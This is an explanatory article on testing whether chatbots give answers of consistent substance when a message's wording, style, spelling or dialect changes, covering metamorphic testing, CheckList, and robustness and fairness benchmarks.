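# Testing whether chatbots answer consistently when the style and wording of a message change

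## What the test measures and where it came from

People may ask a chatbot the same question in full, polite sentences or in a few words with typing mistakes. A test of wording robustness measures whether the substance of the chatbot's answer stays the same. Testers write several versions of one request, send each to the chatbot and compare the answers. The idea comes from a 1990s technique for testing programs whose output was hard to check.

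A question about leftovers will do as an example. Here it is in five wordings:

- Neutral: How long does cooked rice keep in the refrigerator?
- Casual: hey how long is cooked rice ok in the fridge
- Formal: I would be grateful if you could tell me how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator.
- Misspelled: How long does cookd rice keep in the refrigirator?
- With synonyms: How long does cooked rice last in the fridge?

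If the chatbot answers the formal version with three courteous paragraphs and the casual one with a single line, few users would mind, and many would prefer it. But if one answer gives four days and another gives ten, somebody may get ill. Other differences are harder to judge. One answer might add that the rice should cool quickly before storage, while another leaves this out, or the chatbot might respond to the misspelled version by asking what the user means. Whether such differences count depends on what the user needed to know. Testers should decide that before they look at any answers, because afterwards it is easy to explain almost any difference away.

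In *ELOQUENT 2024*, Sahlgren, Karlgren and colleagues (2024) distinguished the style of a model's answers from their content. They ran a shared task, in which several research teams put the same prompts to their models. They expect a language model to adapt its style to the user's, as people do in conversation, and regard this as desirable. But they worry that the content may change too, so that users who write in one dialect or register systematically get different information from users who write in another.

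In one of their prompts, someone playing football with "college" friends asked for help with the rules; a variant said "university" instead. Four of the five models explained American football when the word was "college" and soccer when it was "university". This may not be a fault, since Americans are more likely to say "college" and the guess will often be right. But a pupil at a British sixth-form college would get the rules of the wrong game.

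The base message is the original wording of a request, and a variant is a rewording that should ask for the same thing. Style is how a message reads as a whole: its formality, politeness, tone, length, spelling or dialect. Lexical variation changes individual words, such as "keep" to "last", and leaves the rest alone. A change is meaning-preserving if a correct answer to the old message is also correct for the new one.

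That last definition depends on the answers, and it is stricter than it looks. Sahlgren and colleagues also included a set of prompts asking for an excuse to send to a boss, to a mother and to a friend. The requests are similar, but an excuse that works well for the boss would be a poor one to send to the mother. The models' outputs differed a great deal, which the organisers called unsurprising.

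Consistency is agreement among a chatbot's answers to different versions of the same message, whether or not the answers are right. Wording robustness is the degree to which the substance of a chatbot's answers stays the same when messages are rephrased without changing their meaning. Testers measure consistency on individual sets of variants and use the results from many sets to estimate wording robustness.

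Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed work from 2019 onwards in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no agreed definition of consistency, and some definitions that contradict each other. Their term "semantic consistency" is the closest to the sense used here, and means that two inputs with the same meaning should produce the same output. *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (2025) applies the word "consistency" both to rewordings and to repeats of an identical prompt, which merges two different sources of variation. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, use "robustness" even more broadly, to cover accuracy, safety, fairness and resistance to attack. A definition that broad suits a survey but is awkward for a test, because a low score would not show which of these had gone wrong.

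### An invariance test needs no answer key

The basic procedure is the invariance test: change the input in a way that should not matter, and check that the output stays put. If *f* is the chatbot, *x* the base message and *x′* a variant, the expectation is

*x′* means the same as *x* ⇒ *f(x′)* agrees in substance with *f(x)*.

Testers don't need to know how long rice keeps to run this test on the rice question. Four days and ten days cannot both be the right limit, so at least one of the answers is wrong. Testers can therefore apply the method to thousands of real messages without paying anyone to write model answers.

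Agreement, however, is little evidence that the answers are correct. If the chatbot answers "three weeks" to all five wordings, it is consistent, but its advice is still dangerous.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an idea of how often this happens. The researchers ran about 560,000 tests of this general kind on three language models, using datasets that included correct answers so that they could compare the two ways of checking. The outputs stood in the expected relation and the original answer was right in about 53 percent of cases. The relation held but the original answer was wrong in another 27 percent. The relation failed although the original answer was right in 11 percent, and both checks failed in 10 percent.

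By these figures, the relation check caught only about a quarter of the wrong original answers. It also found problems that the answer key missed, because the key covers only the original input and not the reworded one. The exact shares give only a rough indication, because the models (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2) are old, some of the tests required a different output instead of the same one, and one of the four tasks allowed several correct answers where the dataset listed one.

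Conflicting answers don't always mean the model is at fault. Cho and colleagues inspected more than 900 of the failures by hand and judged 62 percent to be real. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty rewording. In one case, a program that was supposed to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", which is too garbled to be a fair test.

### From shortest paths to CheckList

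In software engineering, a test oracle is a way to tell whether a program's output is correct, and the lack of one is called the oracle problem. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way around it. Their clearest example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, it is hard to confirm that no shorter route exists. But a tester can swap the start and the destination and run the program again. The distance should be the same both ways, so if the two results differ, the program has a bug.

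Chen and colleagues required the distance to stay the same but allowed the path to differ, much as a chatbot may give the same advice in different words. Chen and colleagues also noted that the swap doesn't work as a test in a network with only one-way links, because the two distances can legitimately differ. In chatbot tests too, the expectation that answers should match comes from knowledge of the subject, so errors in that knowledge make the test faulty.

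The expected link between the outputs is called a metamorphic relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey Chen co-wrote, divides the work into four steps: testers choose source inputs, transform them into follow-up inputs, run the system on both, and check whether the outputs satisfy the relation. In the survey's example, the system labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change the label.

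This works because the system has only three labels to choose from. Whether a synonym is harmless depends on which output the tester measures, since on a finer scale "excellent" should score higher than "good". Cho and colleagues make the same point about replacing "great" with "superb".

Cho and colleagues searched for papers that used metamorphic relations to test language systems, excluding those that tested only for bias. They found none from before 2018, twenty years after the technique was first reported. They collected 191 relations from the 44 papers that qualified, and by far the most common requirement was that the output stay equivalent.

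The work that made the approach familiar to language researchers was CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*. They complained that a single accuracy figure on a benchmark hides where a model fails. CheckList is a grid. Its rows are abilities, such as handling negation or coping with typing errors, and its columns are three types of test, two of which they took, with acknowledgement, from metamorphic testing. They tried it out on commercial services that rate the sentiment of a text, among them Google's:

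| Test type | What the tester does | Example | Failure rate, Google's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple cases with known answers | "The food is not poor" should come out positive or neutral | 54.2% |
| Invariance | Makes a change that should not matter | A tweet to an airline names Canada instead of Cuba; the sentiment should stay the same | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change with a predictable effect | "You are lame" goes on the end of a tweet; the sentiment should not become more positive | 34.6% |

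Only the first type needs an answer key. Several of the invariance tests bear directly on wording. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed between 5 and 11 percent of the three commercial services' ratings. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested two research models that decide whether two questions are duplicates. Both models were more accurate than humans on the standard benchmark, yet replacing a word with a synonym changed about 13 percent of their decisions. One replacement that changed a model's decision was "organised" for "organized".

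These rates are from 2019 and 2020, for systems that are now outdated, but the method is still current. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) lists paraphrases and synonym swaps among the typical relations for language models.

### What changed with chatbots

The systems tested in CheckList returned a label and a probability, so comparing two outputs took one line of code. Even so, Ribeiro and colleagues allowed some tolerance, counting an invariance failure only if the label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. Chatbot outputs are harder to compare because they are paragraphs, and two sound answers to the same question rarely match word for word.

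The two standards can give very different results. *Are LLMs reliable?* (2025) reports on models that wrote clinical notes several times from the same prompt. The rate of consistent output ranged from 0 to 100 percent across models, while similarity of meaning stayed above 96 percent for all of them. Under an exact comparison, some models would have failed even though their notes hardly differed in content.

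Testers therefore have to compare meanings, usually with software, which makes mistakes. Cho and colleagues used a numerical similarity score for question answering, and 31 percent of the false alarms on that task occurred because the score failed to recognize that "unknown" and another phrasing meant the same thing. For factual questions, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, instead graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. These labels are easy to compare, but assigning them again requires an answer key. For some requests, checking whether the answers match makes little sense. Faghih and colleagues point out that variety can be welcome in summaries and creative writing, so a user who asks twice for a birthday poem has no reason to object to getting two different poems.

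The second change is that chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get different answers. This variation is called sampling noise. A tester who sends the neutral and casual rice questions once each cannot tell whether conflicting answers came from the wording or from chance. Setting the model to always pick the most likely word helps, though Zheng and colleagues warn that hardware and software details can still make the output vary.

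Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Only 28 percent failed on all ten runs, but 62 percent failed on most of them, so the researchers concluded that randomness was not a major concern. However, the other 38 percent failed on half the runs or fewer, so randomness may matter more than they concluded.

Cho and colleagues kept the instruction to the model fixed (such as "decide whether this statement follows") and reworded only the text it applied to. A chatbot user's message contains both the instruction and the material, so a casual rewording changes both, and results from tests with a fixed instruction may not apply to chatbot conversations.

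A sentiment classifier handles each tweet on its own, but a chatbot's answer also depends on earlier messages in the conversation. If a tester sends all five rice questions in one chat, the later answers will probably echo the first and make the chatbot look more consistent than it is, so each variant needs a fresh conversation. Even then, testing a single exchange may miss differences that appear later, because a curt opening could lead to a shorter first answer, a different follow-up question from the user, and a different outcome several messages later.

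Two other kinds of test use many of the same methods. One is the fairness test, which checks whether a chatbot treats people differently because of their social group. Testers often run it by changing a group marker, which is anything in a message that signals a social group, such as a name, a pronoun or a dialect feature. Because dialect is also a matter of style, the same pair of messages can appear in both a fairness test and a test of wording robustness.

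In an adversarial test, someone deliberately searches for an input that makes the model fail. Faghih and colleagues say their paraphrases differ from such inputs because the paraphrases reflect the natural variety of ordinary users' language.

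## Deciding whether a change tests robustness or fairness

A tester can send the rice question to a chatbot in formal and then in casual English, or keep the wording and tell the chatbot that the user is called Emily in one run and Lakisha in the other. Both are counterfactual tests, in which the tester changes one factor, keeps the rest the same and attributes any change in the output to that factor. The first is a robustness test, which checks the claim that wording does not matter, and the second is a fairness test, which checks the same claim about group membership.

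Whether testers are making a claim about robustness or fairness determines which results count as bad. Suppose they put 1,000 questions to a chatbot in standard English and again in a dialect, and 100 answers change, 50 from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. The flip rate, the share of compared pairs in which the answer changes, is 10 percent. The chatbot is clearly sensitive to wording, but dialect speakers get as many correct answers as everyone else. Suppose another chatbot changes only 40 answers, all from right to wrong. Its flip rate is 4 percent, so it scores better on robustness, but it is less fair because its dialect users lose four correct answers in every hundred questions.

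### Individual fairness is a robustness condition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly. They had in mind decisions such as which credit card to advertise to whom. Their system *M* gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and for any two people *x* and *y* they require

*D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)*.

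Here *d(x, y)* is the distance between the two people for the task at hand, and *D* is the distance between their distributions of outcomes. This requirement, called a Lipschitz condition, means that the distributions may differ by no more than the people do.

The same formula describes wording robustness when it compares two messages instead of two people. Suppose a chatbot answers the formal rice question with "four days" 90 percent of the time and "ten days" 10 percent of the time, but gives those answers to the casual question 70 and 30 percent of the time. One measure that Dwork and colleagues use for *D* is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is ½(|0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3|) = 0.2. The two questions mean the same, so *d* should be 0, and the chatbot fails because *D* is larger than *d*. The formula also suits systems whose answers vary by chance, because it compares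 distributions rather than single answers.

The hard decisions are all about how to define the distance *d*. Nobody will dispute that a misspelled rice question is at distance 0 from the correctly spelled one. The distance between the football question with "college" and the one with "university" is harder to set, because the word is weak evidence about which game the user plays. Dwork and colleagues wanted the distance to be public and open to revision, and they expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They admitted that justifying such a measure is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. In robustness testing, the tester usually sets the distance alone, by declaring that two wordings mean the same thing.

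A system that treats everyone identically satisfies the condition, just as a chatbot that always answers "three weeks" is consistent. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the most useful system that satisfies the condition.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, wrote down a version for text. Let *f(x)* be the score that a classifier gives to a text, and let *Φ(x)* be a set of edited copies of that text. They require

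*|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε* for every *x′* in *Φ(x)*,

where *ε* is the tolerance. If the copies swap one identity term for another, this is a fairness test. If they are paraphrases, it is a robustness test, and nothing else in the formula has to change. Their example was a model that scores comments for toxicity. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 percent. To reduce such gaps, they borrowed a training method from work on adversarial robustness.

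However, some swaps should change the answer. Garg and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", so requiring equal scores could harm the more vulnerable group. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. A chatbot example would be a question about pregnancy symptoms from a man and from a woman. Testers have to remove these pairs from a fairness test, as they remove faulty paraphrases from a robustness test, because the two messages should get different answers.

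### Counterfactual fairness and performance gaps

An edited text is not the same thing as a different person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, asked what a system would have predicted for the same individual if that individual had belonged to another group. With *A* for the group, *X* for the other facts about the person and *Ŷ* for the prediction, they require

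*P(Ŷ(A ← a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A ← a′) = y | X = x, A = a)*,

where the arrow means "set the group to this value". The calculation needs a causal model of how the facts come about. It first uses what is known about the person to estimate background factors that the group does not cause. It then sets the group to the other value, lets everything that depends on the group change with it, and works out the new prediction.

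"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices only by colour overcharges members of this group, even though it never asks about ethnicity. Removing information about a person's group from the input therefore does not guarantee fair treatment.

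Like the red car, dialect can put a group at a disadvantage. A chatbot that does not know a user's name or ethnicity may still give worse answers to a way of writing that is more common in one group. A name swap changes only Emily's name, but if she had grown up in another community, her vocabulary, her spelling and perhaps the questions she asks might also have been different. Garg and colleagues accept this limit in their method and say that they intervene on words, not on people's identities. Without a credible causal model of how upbringing shapes a chat message, testers have little choice but to do the same.

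Another approach is to collect real, unedited messages from each group and compare how often the chatbot answers correctly. The difference, called a performance gap, reflects everything that varies between the groups, such as topic, difficulty and style. This makes it closer to what users experience, but it doesn't show what caused the difference. If one group asks harder questions, a gap will appear even if the chatbot would answer the same question equally well for both groups.

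A system can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Garg and colleagues describe a model that is right whenever a group is mentioned in its usual contexts, but wrong whenever testers swap it into another group's contexts. The model has no performance gap on real data, but it fails on the edited pairs.

### Where benchmark designers drew the line

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform that ranks language models on several qualities besides accuracy, including robustness and fairness. To test robustness, the platform automatically adds typing errors, changes punctuation and capitals, or expands and contracts words. To test fairness, it automatically replaces "he" with "they", or "James" with a name more common in another ethnic group, such as "Jamal". In both cases it checks whether the model's prediction changes. Dynaboard has no dialect test, so it was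 easy to classify mechanical slips as tests of robustness and changes to names, pronouns and gendered nouns as tests of fairness.

The example of the two chatbots shows a weakness in the fairness score. Ma and colleagues describe the score both as the number of labels that flip and as the difference in accuracy, but these are different quantities. If 50 labels flip from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, 100 labels have flipped but accuracy is unchanged. Some of the edits were also faulty. The program could turn the restaurant "Red Robin" into "Red Kayla", and it changed "Mothers should nurse at night" to "Fathers should nurse at night" in a passage about breast infection. Such errors were rare, appearing in three of the 122 sentences spot-checked for the gender edits. Ma and colleagues worried that the score might give people a false sense of fairness, but they preferred an imperfect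 measure to none.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models and classed misspellings and changed capitals as tests of robustness. It classed converting text from standard American English to African American English as a test of fairness, along with swapping terms for the race or gender of people in the text. This division follows the social meaning of an edit, although both kinds of edit give the model unfamiliar spellings and words.

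HELM uses a worst-case score for both robustness and fairness, so a model gets credit for a question only if it answers every version correctly. Robustness, fairness and accuracy were strongly correlated, partly because a model has to answer questions correctly to score well on any of them. Accuracy still dropped steeply in some cases. TNLG v2, a model with 530 billion parameters, fell from 72.6 to 38.9 percent on questions about stories when the text contained robustness edits. A model this fragile would probably lose accuracy on dialect too, so its low fairness score would be weak evidence of a problem with dialect in particular. To separate general fragility from the effect of dialect, testers need a paraphrase baseline, which is the amount of change that harmless rewording of similar size produces.

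Liang and colleagues also measured performance gaps between groups wherever a dataset recorded people's groups, because edited texts start from one group's writing and may miss how another group writes. The model OPT predicted tweets by White Americans better than tweets in African American English (1.506 versus 2.114 bits per byte, where lower is better).

### Same message, different user name

The cleanest way to keep wording out of a fairness test is to leave the message unchanged. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness towards the person using the chatbot, rather than towards someone it assesses, such as a job applicant. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15 percent of a user's chats. The researchers sent the first message of a real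 conversation again with a different stored name and compared the responses.

The study tested six OpenAI models on about 1.1 million distinct messages, sorted into 66 tasks such as writing a story or a CV. The names suggested one of two genders and one of four ethnic groups. Another language model, called a judge model, rated the quality of the responses and checked whether pairs of them reflected a harmful stereotype.

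Chance alone can produce pairs of replies that match a stereotype. Suppose a chatbot asked for project ideas suggests teaching half the time and engineering half the time, whoever asks. In a quarter of random pairs, the woman will get teaching and the man engineering, and in another quarter the reverse will happen. Eloundou and colleagues therefore used a measure that, unlike a flip rate, accounts for direction. They subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero in this case.

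They found no significant difference in response quality between groups. On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 percent for every model. Story writing had the highest rate, above 2 percent for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the other models stayed below 1 percent on every task. OpenAI's public summary, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), also reports that less than 1 percent of name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype. That figure has a different denominator because it includes only cases in which the responses differed.

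The results for gender are more reliable than those for ethnicity. The judge model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users. An early version of the grading instructions revealed which group had received each response, and the judge model then labelled nearly any difference as harmful. Hiding the groups reduced the problem.

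A fairness result can depend on wording. In one example, a user asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. The mix of teaching and engineering ideas varied with the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference between the names disappeared. A fairness test that uses only one wording per request may therefore find a bias that disappears after a trivial edit, or miss one that would appear with different wording. Testing each name with several wordings guards against both errors.

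Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their name-based method also cannot detect effects of how different groups write or what they write about.

### Dialect belongs in both tests

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, put both words in their title. They hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other speakers checked that the result sounded natural, and non-speakers checked that no essential information was missing. The collection, called ReDial, has known correct answers, so a lower score on the rewritten problems means worse answers and not just different ones. These are some of the results, from late 2024, when the models received each problem without extra instructions:

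| Model | Standard English, % correct | African American English, % correct | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 | −2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | −11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | −6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | −0.9 |
| Average of all models tested | 59.7 | 52.9 | −6.8 |

The drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3 8B. About four fifths of GPT-4o's loss came from the planning problems, where its score fell from 78.3 to 31.2 percent. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step shrank its overall gap to 4.3 points. A gap that changes so much with one added instruction is a poor basis for generalizing about how a model treats dialect. Newer models also reason step by step by default, as did o1-preview, which had one of the smallest gaps.

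To test whether models do worse on dialect only because the text is unusual, Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the standard English problems until the text was as surprising to a model as the dialect version. The two larger models in this comparison still did worse on the dialect, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the drop. Some of it may come from lost precision. One rewrite replaced "encode the answer" with "wrap it up", and a person who did not know the task might also miss that instruction.

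The scores directly support the robustness claim, because they are lower when the same problem is worded differently. The fairness claim also requires that speakers of African American English write to chatbots this way. Many people write differently from how they speak, and some switch to standard English for a machine. Lin and colleagues regard that switch as part of the harm, since users should not have to change their language to get good service. This view is reasonable, but it makes the size of the harm hard to measure with a benchmark. The gap real users experience depends on how often each group uses the style.

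Other researchers have run nearly the same test under other names. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a program that applies grammar rules to turn standard American English into six other varieties, including Indian and Singaporean English. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o mini scored 87.7 percent in standard English, 85.4 in Indian English and 84.6 in Singaporean English.

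Pan and colleagues emphasise larger drops, of up to about 20 percent, which they get by counting only questions that the model answered correctly in standard English. This selection inflates the effect because the score starts at 100 percent and can only fall, and answers that were right by luck are likely to be wrong on a second try. A harmless paraphrase would therefore also produce some drop. For GPT-4o mini on a broad knowledge test, the drop for Singaporean English was 2.8 points over nearly all questions and 11.2 points over the selected ones.

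Their analysis of single grammar rules is more useful. They looked closely at three rules: using "it" in place of "there" (as in "it's a problem with this"), leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun, and using "y'all". On questions where a rule applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45 percent of the loss, and for 64 to 85 percent in the American dialects. Several dialects share these features. In such cases the model's difficulty is with a grammatical form rather than with a particular group, although the groups that use the form still get worse answers.

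Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, treated dialect as a robustness question. Native speakers and long-term residents rewrote 400 standard Vietnamese items for six regions. Across ten models, dialect lowered the average score by 2.82 percentage points. The loss reached 6.17 points for one central region, while northern wording, the closest to the standard, raised scores by 0.42 points. GPT-4o lost two points or less in every region.

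The design is almost the same as ReDial's. The main difference is whether the researchers draw a conclusion about the speakers. Every dialect test is a robustness test, and it also becomes a fairness test when someone shows that the style is characteristic of a group and that the change puts that group at a disadvantage.

### Second-language errors, politeness and slang

Indian and Singaporean English have their own grammars and are not faulty English. A learner's message, such as "How many days cooked rice is good in fridge?", does contain errors, but they are not random. People whose first language has no articles often leave them out in English, while anyone might misspell "refrigerator" as "refrigirator". Random typing errors are therefore a poor substitute for learners' errors. Errors may also differ in their effects. Pan and colleagues found that leaving out "the" rarely lowered accuracy,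 whereas moving a phrase to the front of the sentence lowered it in all three of their models.

Another test is to tell a chatbot that the user speaks little English. Eloundou and colleagues cite work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024), who added a description of the user to multiple-choice questions and found that GPT-4 was less accurate for users described as having lower English proficiency. Because only the description changed, the result shows how the model responds to a stated identity but not how it would respond to a message that simply contains errors.

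A change in politeness is best treated as a test of robustness unless evidence links it to a particular group, because anyone in a hurry may leave out "please". Comparing a curt message with a polite one shows only how the chatbot responds to curtness. Curtness could vary by nationality, since a direct request that is normal in one language may sound curt when translated literally into another. But to conclude that the chatbot disadvantages a nationality without relying on a stereotype, a tester would need real messages showing that people of that nationality write to chatbots more curtly.

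Slang raises the same problem with age. The most closely related large study is *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, by Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025). They took 8,011 real conversations between various chatbots and 1,396 people whose age, gender, ethnicity and other details were on record. They placed each conversation before a new, identically worded question, such as whether a symptom called for a doctor or what starting salary to expect, and compared the answers of two models, Llama 3 and Qwen3. A doctor had checked that the right advice did not depend on the user's group.

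In some areas, the answers differed significantly between groups on more than half of the questions. Both models recommended lower salaries to most non-White users than to White ones. Older users were less likely to be told to see a doctor for the same symptoms and more likely to get answers that fit a conservative outlook, and the salaries recommended to them were lower. The average salary differences were small, though, at most just over $400. With thousands of conversations, even a slight shift can be statistically significant, so the share of affected questions doesn't show how large the effects are.

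The title claims more than the design can support, because a whole conversation contains more than a way of talking. Many participants had been told to discuss their values or something controversial, and Kearney and colleagues acknowledge that some may have mentioned their age or background outright. If an older user has just defended conservative views, a later answer that leans the same way may be a response to those views. The effects of ethnicity and region are also hard to separate, because most of the Black participants came from Africa.

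The study shows that something in earlier messages affects models' answers when it should not, which is worrying, but it does not isolate the effect of slang. To do that, testers would have to keep the topic and facts fixed and change only the slang, for example by sending "is day-old rice sketchy" and "is day-old rice risky". Any conclusion about age would again need evidence on who uses the word, and for slang this evidence goes out of date quickly.

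### Variation that users may want

Models adapt to the style of the text before them, as the organisers of ELOQUENT expected. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen models continue existing dialogues and compared the results with the original human replies. The models matched the length and vocabulary of the previous turn more closely than random replies did, and often more closely than the people had. Chat-trained versions generally matched the previous turn less closely than versions without that training. The dialogues came from films, radio interviews and language exercises, so the size of the effect may differ in real chats.

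A casual reply to a casual message is rarely a problem, but it is less clear whether a chatbot should also reply in the user's dialect. Liang and colleagues raise this question but do not answer it. An imitation of the dialect can be clumsy or seem mocking, so some users may prefer a plain reply in standard English.

The practical solution is to score style and substance separately. Substance includes the facts and figures, the warnings, the recommended action, and whether the chatbot answers at all. "About four days" and "Cooked rice keeps for approximately four days" differ only in style, so they pass. If only the casual answer leaves out the advice about cooling the rice, that counts as a change in substance. Simplified explanations need particularly careful checking because a shorter text can lose a condition or an exception without anyone noticing.

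It also matters what the chatbot is adapting to. Writing in short, plain sentences gives some indication of the reply a user wants, but a name does not. Eloundou and colleagues set out both sides: personalisation by group might please more users on average, but nobody can reliably infer a person's group from a name. They found that a model might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. OpenAI reports that stories for users with female-sounding names more often had female protagonists, which some users might welcome and others might not. There is room for argument about creative requests like these, but almost none about factual questions, because the correct answer to a question such as how long rice keeps does not depend on who asks.

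The table applies to changes in substance. If only the tone of the reply changes, testers should record it separately.

| What the tester changes | What a change in substance is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Random typing errors, punctuation or a synonym | Poor robustness |
| The user's stored name, with the same message | Unfairness |
| A name or pronoun in the message | Unfairness, if the correct answer is the same for both groups |
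| Dialect | Poor robustness; also unfairness, if speakers write to chatbots this way and get worse answers |
| Errors typical of second-language writers | Poor robustness; also unfairness, if learners' real messages contain these errors and get worse answers |
| Politeness or slang | Poor robustness, unless real messages tie the style to a group |
| Nothing; the tester compares real messages from two groups | A performance gap, with the cause unknown |

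## Writing the variants and checking that they mean the same

A rewording that accidentally changes the meaning can make a consistent chatbot look inconsistent, so testers need to know exactly what they changed and have evidence that the meaning stayed the same.

### Kinds of change, from typing errors to added text

Typing errors change the meaning least. Most people can read "How long does cookd rice keep?" without trouble. But one wrong or missing letter can produce a different word, as when "rice" becomes "ice" or "not" becomes "now". Errors in numbers are riskier still, because if a program swaps the digits in "15 mg", no reader could tell that "51 mg" was a mistake. Exempting numbers and negations from random errors is safest.

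Synonyms are harder to get right, because few words are interchangeable everywhere. "Last" can replace "keep" in the rice question but not in "keep the rice cold". Technical terms cause the most trouble. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a language model replace words with synonyms in three benchmarks and told it to preserve specialist terms. One question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The model changed the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student might still work out the answer, but the question no longer tests whether the student knows the theory's name.

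Such errors affect the results. Across 23 models, synonyms lowered MMLU scores by 7.72 percentage points on average, while changes to sentence structure lowered them by only 1.64. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on grammar, but part of the gap may come from technical terms that the synonyms spoiled. The two drops were much closer, at 3.38 and 2.72 points, on SQuAD, a benchmark where models had to find the answer in a passage. The rewriting model had to leave that answer unchanged.

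Changing the sentence structure keeps the main words but rearranges them. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Pat loves Chris" and "Chris is loved by Pat". This usually changes only the emphasis, but sometimes it also changes the meaning. "Everyone in the house speaks two languages" allows each person to speak a different pair, whereas "Two languages are spoken by everyone in the house" suggests that they all speak the same two.

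Tone and politeness affect the whole message. "Tell me how long cooked rice keeps" and "Could you please tell me how long cooked rice keeps?" are the same request. An agitated version, such as "How long does cooked rice keep?? I need to know NOW", may differ in meaning because it suggests that somebody has already eaten the rice. A good answer might then mention symptoms of food poisoning.

Making a message more formal often means replacing vague or affectionate words with more precise ones, which may be wrong. Chataigner and colleagues gave their rewriting models an example from earlier research in which "i love watchin my lil guy" becomes "I enjoy watching my companion". The "lil guy" is probably a small child or a pet, but a companion could be an adult partner. Jargon also gives information about the writer, since someone who asks about a "myocardial infarction" instead of a "heart attack"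 has probably had some medical training. A more technical reply is then reasonable, as long as the advice is the same.

The largest change is to surround the request with irrelevant text. The request can stay word for word the same, but truly irrelevant text is hard to write. "It rained all day here" is harmless before the rice question, but if the user writes "My sister is coming on Sunday" instead, a helpful reader would take them to be asking whether the rice will keep until Sunday.

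Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, used most of these kinds of change in a single study. They took 12,000 instructions and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write two variants of each instruction under each of five strategies:

- Paraphrase: reorganise the sentences and change much of the wording.
- Added context: surround the task with unrelated facts or stories.
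- Style: rewrite the instruction as, for example, a legal contract, an advertisement or casual chat.
- Ambiguity: add hedges such as "roughly" and conditions such as "if applicable".
- Noise: add typing errors, stray punctuation and irregular spacing.

With the originals, this made 132,000 messages. The ambiguity strategy does not preserve meaning, although Xie and colleagues describe all five strategies as semantically equivalent. For example, it might change "Name ten vegetables" to "Name roughly ten vegetables". A list of ten is a correct answer to both messages, but a list of eleven is correct only for the variant. If the chatbot lists ten vegetables for the base message and eleven for the variant, the answers differ and both are right. An invariance test therefore needs equivalence in both directions, so that any correct answer to either message is also a correct answer to the other.

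### Rules, language models and real users

A rule-based program makes exactly the edit its author specified, every time. This suits typing errors and simple grammatical changes. Kostić and colleagues used rules to decide which sentences to restructure. They used a parser, a program that labels the grammatical parts of a sentence, to find places where one of eight changes was possible. To be changed from active to passive, for instance, a sentence needed a direct object, a subject other than "it", and a main verb other than "have". The last condition rules out sentences such as "A fridge is had by most kitchens". A language model then wrote the new sentence.

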